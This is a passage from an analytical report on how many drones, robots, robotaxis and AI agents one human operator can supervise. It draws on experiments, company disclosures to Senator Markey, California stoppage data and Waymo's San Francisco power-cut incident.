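Cummings and Mitchell fixed the number of machines at four and measured how long each one waited for help. Twelve people, nine of them military officers or trainees, supervised simulated drones that attacked air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to change the plans when targets or danger areas changed and, in most versions, give the orders to arm and fire. Everyone trained for at least 90 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

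Each participant used one of four kinds of decision support:

- **Manual:** a text table of targets and times.
- **Passive:** the same information as a coloured timeline.
- **Active:** the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- **Superactive:** the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

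Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. On average, unnoticed problems accounted for 264 seconds of waiting and queues for 35 seconds. Another 82 seconds passed while operators worked out and entered a solution. The queueing model for hospital robots, in which the operator notices every stopped robot immediately, would have left out most of this delay.

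Cummings and Mitchell couldn't directly observe whether an operator had noticed a problem, so they counted it as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing with any drone. This measure would also count an operator who was silently thinking about the problem as unaware, and it could miss cases where an operator busy with one drone hadn't noticed that another was in trouble. The split between causes is therefore approximate, although the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large.

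In the busier session, adding the waits cut estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The cut was 36% even with automatic arming and firing. The active display was meant to prevent overload but seems to have caused some. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, partly because accepting one suggestion sometimes created a new conflict, and they lost track of the drones. Their estimated capacity was fewer than the four drones they had.

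Only three people tried each kind of decision support, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking. Having more events had a statistically significant effect on unnoticed waiting, while decision support had no significant effect overall. Every participant also completed both sessions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a busier mission leaves more problems unnoticed than that any one display is best.

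### How the number depends on what is automated

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in nine simulated set-ups from earlier research. In all nine, automation handled the basic motion of the aircraft. The set-ups differed in who chose the routes and who made mission decisions, such as what to attack. In the table, "consent" and "exception" stand for management by consent and management by exception.

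| What the person supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no further help | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Person | 2 |
| Small drones with sound alerts | Person | Consent | 2 |
| Drones with varying automation | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones with proposed plans | Consent | Consent | 4 |
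| Combat drones attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options or consent | 5 |
| Flying weapons that search for targets | Automatic | Exception or consent | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Cruise missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

People handled 4 or 5 vehicles when software proposed routes and actions for their approval, and 8 to 12 when they no longer had to approve each route. The cruise missile operators still made the mission decisions but did little else. A missile also flies fast and in one direction, so it has little time or fuel for anything beyond a change of target. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart but don't run their missions.

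Cummings and her co-authors assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies designed for other purposes, and they describe the levels as approximate. Researchers in the original studies mostly relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so the standard may differ from row to row. Some of the maximums may also reflect the design of the experiment. In one study, people had at most four drones to control, so a result of four doesn't show that five would have been too many.

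The number of vehicles a person can control may also exceed the number that gives the best result. The same article describes a model of combat drone missions that adds up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays. Performance was best with two to four drones and dropped significantly beyond about five.

### How researchers measure workload

The number of machines doesn't show how hard the person is working. For this, researchers mostly use questionnaires, secondary tasks and body sensors.

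The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The questionnaire is easy to administer and widely accepted, but it relies on memory and can't be used to warn anyone during the task.

Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, tried to predict operators' workload ratings from records of what they did. Twelve pilots each supervised 12 simulated food-delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute trial, a section of airspace closed and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones. After each trial, the pilot filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Using data from ten of the pilots, the researchers trained software to predict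 whether a rating would be above or below the median. It was right about 76% of the time for effort, 75% for mental demand and 64% to 66% for time pressure and frustration, compared with about 50% for guessing. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four ratings.

The experiment took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, so pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who entered them. The predictions might not hold for a pilot who enters commands alone. The results still suggest that ordinary logs contain some information about workload, though not enough to replace asking the operator.

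A secondary task measures how much attention operators have to spare. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo), 48 people used simulated robots to look for bombs and mines, alone or in pairs. A question from a "commander" appeared in a chat window every 12 to 13 seconds, along with four or five irrelevant messages. With 14 robots, people in pairs answered 42% more questions than people working alone. They also reported 27% less time pressure on a questionnaire similar to the NASA-TLX, so the two measures agreed. However, answers earned no points, so some people may have ignored the questions even when they had attention to spare.

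Each person in a pair kept over 35% fewer robots active than someone working alone. Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out doesn't always mean worse performance, but their results only partly support this. A pair found about 30 mines in 20 minutes while a single person found 28, so the second person added little. Whetten and colleagues think this is because most of the mines were near the doors of buildings, and those farther away were hard to find. The pairs may have had spare attention partly because there wasn't enough useful work for two.

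Body sensors can track workload during a task by recording signals such as heart rate, breathing and voice. Software learns which patterns go with a heavy load. According to *One size does not fit all*, the aim is a system that detects when an operator is overloaded or tired and intervenes before performance suffers. This is difficult because a racing heart may come from stress or physical movement as well as mental work.

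Performance is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Multimodal workload assessment during simulator-based instrument flight training*, some trainee pilots flew accurately despite a high workload, while others made larger errors under a moderate one. The study's categories are exploratory, but a supervisor who is still getting good results may likewise have no attention left for the next problem.

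### When the number of machines changes

Robots break down, run out of power or move to another operator, so the number one person supervises can change during a shift. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies, with 34 people in total, to test how such changes affect workload (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*). Participants watched 7-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

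In the first study, 16 people watched clips of between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, workload was equal or higher after a reduction and equal or lower after an increase, while accuracy hardly differed. Ten drones would therefore tend to feel harder to someone who had just watched 12 than to someone who had just watched 8.

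In the second study, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. A change of four produced a similar pattern, but with changes of eight or more the effect on workload disappeared. Accuracy now fell after an increase and rose after a reduction. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change prompts people to start afresh, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline, and the ratings showed the opposite. They judged the patterns from graphs of averages and standard errors and reported no significance tests.

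The findings matter for control rooms that relieve a busy operator by taking away one or two machines. The number of machines per operator falls immediately, but the operator may not feel the benefit straight away. How long this delay lasts is unknown because each clip took only seconds. Participants also only watched the drones, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that in practice software would do most of this monitoring while people handled new problems.

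### Recent experiments with drones, road vehicles and ships

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a building inspection by up to 15 simulated drones as a three-dimensional miniature. The pilots could watch the whole fleet, redraw a route, or fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own. The researchers measured situation awareness with a standard technique that asks people about the current state of the mission. Pilots maintained their awareness with 5 to 10 drones, but with more, they stopped following the fleet as a whole and mostly reacted to alerts.

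This change matters because the fleet may still look well supervised, since a pilot who responds to every alert will have a good record even while knowing little about the drones that haven't raised one. The limit of ten comes from six pilots in a stable, carefully planned setting, so bad weather or poor planning could lower it. The display's design also mattered. An early version automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, which let pilots take control faster but made them lose sight of the wider mission.

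*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested whether signals that people can feel, such as vibrations, help them monitor ground and aerial vehicles. Compared with a purely visual display, these signals improved situation awareness without raising workload. However, participants rated their own awareness, so they may not have noticed more hazards.

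In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) measured how many requests for help from self-driving cars a person can handle at once. In a simulator, 23 people guided one to four cars through roadworks. All the requests arrived together, and each participant had two minutes to deal with them. Depending on the trial, participants chose from paths the car suggested, placed points for it to follow or drew its path with the mouse.

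Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse. They preferred choosing from suggested paths, and resolved the fewest requests when drawing paths. At the standard zoom, a car needed at least three choices of path, seven sets of points or ten drawn paths to get through. Four cars therefore needed at least 12 inputs with suggested paths and at least 40 with drawn ones. The software allowed up to seven requests at once, but Colley and colleagues stopped at four because a pilot test had shown that four were already very demanding.

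Four simultaneous requests could come from a fleet much larger than four. If cars rarely need help, one person might look after dozens and almost never face four requests at once. But a flood or a network failure could stop many cars together, and the average rate of requests would then be a poor guide to staffing. The experiment also had no communication delays and no other vehicles to monitor between requests. The HAVOC project, which Colley and colleagues discuss, came closer to an ordinary shift by having 15 people monitor ten automated trucks and assist in five events. Participants mainly complained of too little information, including a lack of all-round vision and uncertainty about when a truck could take over again.

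Research has yet to show that one person can supervise several ships. In a sea trial described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts took control of a real autonomous vessel while imagining that they were also responsible for nine other ferries. The researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload and trust.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) discusses a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, spending about 10 minutes on each every hour. Six ships would take up the full hour, leaving no time for breaks or for dealing with a ship in trouble. According to the review, current displays are poorly suited to monitoring even one uncrewed ship.

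### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field test was part of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop large groups of robots for use in cities. The programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots (*GURU*, 2026). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the programme's final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for printed tags that represented clues, explosives and enemy fighters. A commander directed them through a virtual-reality headset from a room with no view of the robots.

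Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots. On the day of an official visit, one commander sent out 74 different robots in the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. That total covers the whole period, so it doesn't mean that 103 were moving at once. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and simulated enemies kept putting robots out of action. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working on tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

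The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these signals to estimate the mental, physical, speech and hearing components of the commanders' workload. It combined these estimates with a figure for visual workload into a score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload.

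The score reached this level in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3.1%. Each estimate covered five seconds, so this was roughly 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Overload occurred in 8 of the 12 recorded shifts, and much of it came in clusters. During the first 35 minutes of the official visit, when the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of that shift.

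The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The communications network had been failing for most of an hour, the control software had crashed, and the commander was trying to give orders to a group of simulated vehicles. The group had just 30 vehicles, so the number of robots doesn't explain the overload. On the day of the visit, the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the same commander was working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. The commander evidently had more trouble finding out what had happened to the robots than sending them out.

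The 3.1% is a rough figure because the workload estimates behind it lack important measurements. The team couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they replaced visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Watching a hundred robots probably strains the eyes more than watching one, which would make the scores too low. Most of the noise readings also failed, and the team filled the gaps with random values similar to the good readings. Stress may have pushed the scores up, since it raised heart and breathing rates and made physical workload look too high.

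About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their workload on a 100-point scale. Their ratings averaged 33, while the software's estimates averaged 47. In one shift, a distraction caused the experimenter to miss the only rating that would have fallen during a period of high workload. Short peaks are easy to miss when workload is rated only at intervals.

In all but one shift, the commander was the only person giving orders to the robots, but had plenty of help. Other team members watched for danger in the field, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on orders. One person walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones after a simulated hit. A team leader gave the commander instructions, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. The team had also written detailed mission plans. A ratio of 100 robots to one operator leaves out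 all these people, so it is a poor measure of how many staff such a group needs.

The commander usually directed robots in groups rather than one at a time. A typical order was to survey a building. The software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Robots that blocked each other first tried to resolve the conflict themselves, and drones with low batteries flew home. The number of orders therefore depended more on the number of buildings than on the number of robots.

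The advantage disappeared when the commander had to choose individual robots. In one shift, the commander couldn't trust the software to separate real drones from simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have injured people in the field. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when picking drones by hand. Both commanders said selecting individual robots increased their workload and left them no attention for the wider mission, and one described it as tedious and prone to error.

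A person can also command a group without checking what each member is doing. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use because the pictures were poor and robots often lost contact. At times, position reports were half a minute or more out of date, and one commander recalled, "We were flying blind." Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked but not what share of the robots' errors the commanders noticed, so their results can't show whether each robot was adequately supervised.

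Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years. The study also didn't test smaller groups of robots, so it can't show how much workload each extra robot added. On the last day, two commanders shared the robots and divided the town between them. One felt this lowered the workload, while the other felt it raised the workload because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

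Other projects use group commands. According to *GURU*, DARPA's CODE programme demonstrated one commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a person types one sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, and software plans the search for one to five drones. Its tests included no human participants, so its effect on an operator's workload is unknown.

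### Why 4, 12 and 100 do not contradict one another

These numbers come from different jobs. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to replan for each of four drones separately, and most also had to order each one to fire. The person supervising 12 cruise missiles only had to decide where they should go. The OFFSET commander gave orders to groups, and software chose the robots and routes.

The fan-out formula gives similar results if it counts commands instead of machines. Suppose the hospital's operator needs 2 minutes to send a robot to collect laundry, and the robot then works for 10 minutes. The operator can supervise six robots. If one 2-minute command sends out a group of five, the operator can manage six groups, or 30 robots. But this works only while the robots don't need individual help. If every robot stops at a different locked door and needs its own 2 minutes of help, the limit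 is six robots again.

The consequences of losing a machine matter too. The OFFSET commander could continue after simulated enemies disabled many of the robots, because others could take over the search. A hospital couldn't accept the same losses among robots carrying blood or medicine. Its operator would have to find out what happened to each lost robot, the kind of work that overloaded the commander at Fort Campbell.

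## What robotaxi and drone operators' records show

Robotaxi companies run their fleets all day on public roads, so their records can capture rare failures that a half-hour experiment would miss. The companies have published a few figures on how many people assist the cars, but much less about how often the cars need help or how long they wait for it.

### Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's driverless taxi service had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Earlier that month, according to Futurism, Waymo's chief safety officer had declined to tell a Congressional hearing how many of these agents the company employed.

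Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 per agent. But many of those vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and need no help with driving. Waymo also reports that its cars drive over four million miles a week. If they average 25 mph, that takes 160,000 hours. A week has 168 hours, so on average about 950 cars are moving at once, or about 14 per agent.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed average speed of 25 mph. City driving, with its stops at traffic lights, may average closer to 15 mph. The same mileage would then take longer, so more cars would be on the road at any moment.

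| Vehicles counted | Number | Vehicles per agent on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 3,000 | 43 |
| On the road, at an average of 15 mph | about 1,590 | 23 |
| On the road, at an average of 25 mph | about 950 | 14 |

These figures are also averages over the whole week. If twice as many cars were out on a Friday evening and the number of agents stayed at 70, the number in the last row would rise from 14 to 27.

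Waymo's other totals support the mileage figure. *Autonomous driving safety*, a forum post relaying the company's published safety data, gives 170 million miles in a December report and 220 million through March 2026. The increase works out to about 3.8 million miles a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives more than 270 million miles through June, which implies about the same pace for the following quarter. All these totals come from Waymo, so their consistency is not independent confirmation.

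Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and should reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. With 70 agents on duty, 20,000 vehicles would mean 286 per agent. To stay at 43 vehicles per agent, Waymo would need about 465 agents on duty.

Keeping one position staffed day and night takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so 70 agents on duty implies a workforce of roughly 300. Dividing the fleet by that workforce gives about ten vehicles per person. The 70 also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, but Waymo doesn't say how large that team is.

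Waymo's agents respond only when a car sends a request and don't watch the cars continuously. The ratio of cars to agents therefore describes how many people are available to respond, not how many cars each person monitors. If a car makes a mistake that its software doesn't detect, it won't send a request, and there may be no agent watching.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies that develop or run self-driving vehicles. He asked how many remote assistants they had and where the assistants were located, how often vehicles requested help per mile or trip, and what share of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan. He also asked for the average and longest times a vehicle waited for a person to respond, and for any internal policies on the number of vehicles per assistant.

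The table combines the companies' replies with follow-up answers from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The replies begin with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Delays are in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second.

| Company | Remote assistants | Frequency of requests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania, no number | "Varies" | Not given |
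| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" in Michigan | Withheld | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | One centre in Las Vegas, no number | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States, no number | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California, no number | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, half of its agents in the Philippines | Withheld | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
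| Zoox | Several US centres, no number | Not given | 333 ms at worst |

None of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Nicole DuPuis, replying for May Mobility, argued that the numbers could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Ryan McNamara, replying for Waymo, called the raw number of requests immaterial because the car resolves the vast majority itself before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting every request as human work, but Markey had also asked what share of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would have addressed much of the objection, and Waymo withheld it too, calling it a trade secret.

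Motional came closest to reporting a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional didn't report the total number of interactions, so its cars could need far less help, or they could now need help with many other things.

The delays in the table mostly measure how long data takes to travel between car and assistant. Markey asked for the time until a person starts dealing with the request, which is closer to wait time. A signal can arrive in 150 milliseconds and then wait in a queue for five minutes. McNamara's letter says the average time from a request to an answer, including the agent's thinking time, is "a matter of seconds", but gives no worst case.

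The letters also show that "remote assistant" covers several jobs. At Waymo, an agent answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car. Zoox's assistants monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. The same number of cars per assistant would therefore mean something different at each company.

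Work schedules also differ. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. An assistant may be able to handle fewer vehicles at the end of a 12-hour shift than at the start.

Zoox says it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The number of cars therefore depends on the assistants' current workload instead of a fixed ratio. Zoox doesn't disclose how busy assistants must be before it acts.

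Waymo's letter lists its operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information the company won't share, but it also gives the figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles. The withheld ratios are presumably more detailed, perhaps broken down by city or time of day, which would make them more useful to a regulator than the worldwide average.

A quick answer from an assistant can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This could look like a success in a log of response times. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

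### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, disclosed more about its remote assistants in 2023, after a serious accident led California to suspend the company's driverless permits. *The New York Times* reported that November that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that it had 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied that the cars were in remote assistance sessions for 2% to 4% of their driving time. Cruise also said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

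The figures are consistent with one another. A car averaging 15 mph would take 10 to 20 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles. Two to four per cent of that time is 12 to 48 seconds, which fits Vogt's description of many sessions as quick confirmations. He added that cars often opened a session before they were sure they needed help, and that many sessions ended before anyone looked.

If each car needs help 4% of the time, one assistant could serve at most 25 cars, and at 2% the limit would be 50. Cruise assigned fewer cars than this to each assistant. An assistant is busy for 30% of the shift with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, and for 80% with 20 cars at 4%. Cruise was leaving its assistants some spare time, as the queueing model suggests a company should if requests for help arrive at random.

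The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is consistent with the ratio of one remote assistant for every 15 or 20 vehicles, because it covers operations staff in general. Per car, the first figure is more than 20 times the second. Critics and defenders of Cruise could each quote an accurate figure and give opposite impressions of how much human labour the cars needed.

### Drone pilots at Wing

Wing, a drone-delivery company owned by Waymo's parent, Alphabet, reportedly lets one pilot in the United States oversee up to 32 aircraft. This figure is more comparable to Waymo's 14 or 23 cars on the road per operator than to its 43 cars owned per operator, because a drone waiting on its charging pad needs no pilot. But 32 is a maximum, and a pilot may have far fewer aircraft in the air for most of the day. It also depends partly on regulators, who must approve giving one pilot several aircraft, so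 it doesn't show how many a pilot could handle.

### Miles per disengagement

For years, the best-known measure of self-driving cars was how far they drove between disengagements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report how far their test cars drove and each time the self-driving system disengaged. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety.

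In 2019, Waymo's test cars drove 1.45 million miles in California and had one disengagement about every 13,200 miles. Cruise's drove 831,040 miles and had one about every 12,200. Neither company thought people could learn much about its technology from these figures.

One problem was that each company decided which events met the definition. In San Francisco, a Cruise test driver once took control to avoid blocking a crosswalk, and the car then ran a red light. Cruise judged that the driver had acted neither out of concern for safety nor because the system had failed, so it left the event out of its report, though another company might have counted it.

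The choice of roads also mattered. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles on freeways and once every 1,000 miles in cities. If it drives 90% of its miles on freeways, it averages one disengagement every 5,300 miles. If the same car drives only half its miles on freeways, the average falls to 1,800. A cautious test driver would lower the figure further by taking over in situations a more relaxed driver would let the car handle.

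A company could therefore report a longer interval between interventions by driving easier roads or by asking its test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

Disengagement reports also covered only cars in testing, so they showed little about a commercial service with nobody in the driver's seat. A California bill in the 2023–24 legislative session would have extended them to all self-driving vehicles with a state permit.

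### What California counts now

Since 2025, companies that carry passengers in self-driving cars in California have had to report when their cars get stuck. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts for a minimum time and from which the car can't proceed without outside help. A normal wait at a red light doesn't count, but if the car then fails to move off and needs help, the stoppage is timed from when the car first stopped.

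Companies include stops of 30 seconds or more in monthly totals for the whole fleet. For stops of at least two minutes during passenger service, they must also report the time, the place, what the car was blocking, whether a passenger was inside and how the stop ended. If staff had to go to the car, the company reports when they set out and arrived.

This is a better record than a disengagement report because it measures what happens to the car and for how long, not just whether a person took over. It also reduces reliance on chance reports from the public. According to a California Assembly document on earlier incidents, the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, since most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice stopped cars.

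The companies had wanted to report only cars that staff had to retrieve in person. San Francisco's transport agencies had argued that data on every call for remote assistance could be useful. The commission's rule falls between the two, so a question that an agent answers in ten seconds does not appear in the data.

From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars had 161,824 stops involving remote assistance over 33.3 million miles, or about one every 206 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At 25 mph, a car would drive for a little over eight hours between these stops. Hubbard doesn't say what length of stop counts.

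The rate also depends on whether we divide stops by miles or rides. Between the second and third quarters, the rate per mile stayed flat, at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. But Waymo's mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, because the cars drove much farther without passengers, so stops per ride rose by about a fifth. McNamara told Markey that requests for assistance per mile had fallen materially over time. The flat rate doesn't disprove this, because it covers only two quarters and most requests may never lead to a reportable stop.

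These data allow a rough estimate of the agents' workload. If the California rate applied to the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, its cars would have about 117 such stops an hour worldwide, or 1.7 an hour for each of the 70 agents. At two minutes per stop, an agent would spend about 6% of the time on them. Either the agents have a lot of spare time, or they spend most of it on brief questions and other tasks that the state doesn't count. Waymo could show which is true by publishing the agents' utilisation.

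### What a long quiet period can establish

Suppose a machine has run for T hours without an intervention. A simple calculation shows how high its true rate of interventions could still be. If interventions happen independently at a steady average rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is:

e^(−rT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a long quiet period would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT = 3.0, so:

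r = 3/T

After 300 hours without an intervention, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one per 100 hours. The rate may be much lower, but showing that it is no higher than one per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without an intervention. A fleet of 100 machines could collect those hours by running for 300 hours each, provided the machines are alike and don't fail for a shared reason. If one intervention occurs during the period, the upper limit rises from about 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the total number of hours.

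The calculation is not valid if someone looks through the records and picks out a period without interventions. A machine that needs help every 100 hours on average will go more than 300 hours without it in about one of every 20 intervals. A company that published only its longest interval could therefore make this machine look at least three times as reliable as it is. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the earlier hours came from a different version of the machine.

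More importantly, the bound applies to interventions, not errors. If the operator notices only a fraction d of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate is:

3/(d × T)

With a detection rate of 50%, 300 hours with no detected errors are consistent with an error every 50 hours, and with a rate of 10%, an error every 10 hours. If nobody is looking, the detection rate is zero and those 300 hours set no limit on the error rate. None of the robotaxi records give a detection rate.

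### The San Francisco power cut

A shared cause can stop many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

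Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo points out some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. It also argues that without expert review, nobody can be sure whether a stopped car needed the help it received.

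Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The authority also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

A surge like the one during the power cut would barely change a quarterly average. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars had about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day across California. The power cut produced 1,593 in 11 hours in one part of one city, with a smaller fleet. Adding that many stops to the quarter's total would raise the rate only from 4.86 to 4.91 per 1,000 miles.

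A plausible but invented example shows how quickly a ratio of cars to agents can become inadequate. Suppose 500 cars are on the road in one city, each needs an agent once an hour, and each request takes a minute. The cars keep about eight agents busy. Then a power outage hits, and each car needs an agent every five minutes, which requires 100 agents. If 60 are available, each car waits over three minutes for help. If only 30 are available, because the others are helping cars elsewhere or lack the right training, the wait is nearly 12 minutes.

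Before the power cut, 60 agents for 500 cars would have looked generous, since they would have been busy only 14% of the time, far below the 70% rule of thumb. Neither the ratio nor the utilisation would have revealed the problem, because both describe a normal day, when cars request help independently of one another.

Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one car before the next could move. An agent who receives requests one at a time from a pool may not see that the cars are part of the same jam.

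Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". The timeline partly supports this, since Waymo kept operating for almost an hour after requests surged. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the study of four simulated drones, argued for regulating how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

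On 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. The company released the number three weeks later but maintained that such data are generally confidential. At a city hearing in March, its representatives still wouldn't give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

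Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there request fewer confirmations and cross intersections more decisively. These changes should prevent the same backlog, but they do so partly by reducing human checks.

It is hard to tell from that day's events whether the check was necessary. Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. If none of those crossings led to a collision and we treat them as independent, the 3/T calculation puts the risk below about one collision in 2,300 crossings. But some cars crossed only after an agent confirmed it was safe, so the figure doesn't show how safely the cars would cross without confirmation. Fewer requests in the next power cut could mean that the cars have become better at judging dark intersections, or only that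 they have stopped requesting confirmation.

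## What usage records of AI agents show

The software that runs AI agents can log every action and every user message, so agents leave a fuller record than robotaxis do. Developers' published records show some agents working longer between interventions, and experienced users approving fewer actions individually. These records reveal little about how closely anyone was watching between interventions.

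### What the measures count

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the payment page of an online shop. The agent works for 4 minutes, then asks which web browsers the page has to support. The programmer answers, and the agent works for another 10 minutes until the programmer notices it editing the wrong file and stops it. The programmer corrects it, and it works for 6 more minutes and finishes. In total it takes 40 actions, such as reading a file or running a test.

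| Measure | Value in this example |
|---|---|
| Turn length (time until the agent finishes, asks or is stopped) | 4, 10 and 6 minutes |
| Steps before intervention | About 13 per turn |
| Interventions per session, after the first instruction | 2 |
| Share of actions approved automatically | 100% if the programmer turned on automatic approval |
| Agents run in parallel | 1, or more if the programmer had other sessions open |

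Turn length and number of steps correspond to miles between disengagements, and the number of agents a person runs in parallel corresponds to cars per remote assistant. Automatic approval has no close equivalent in robotaxi records.

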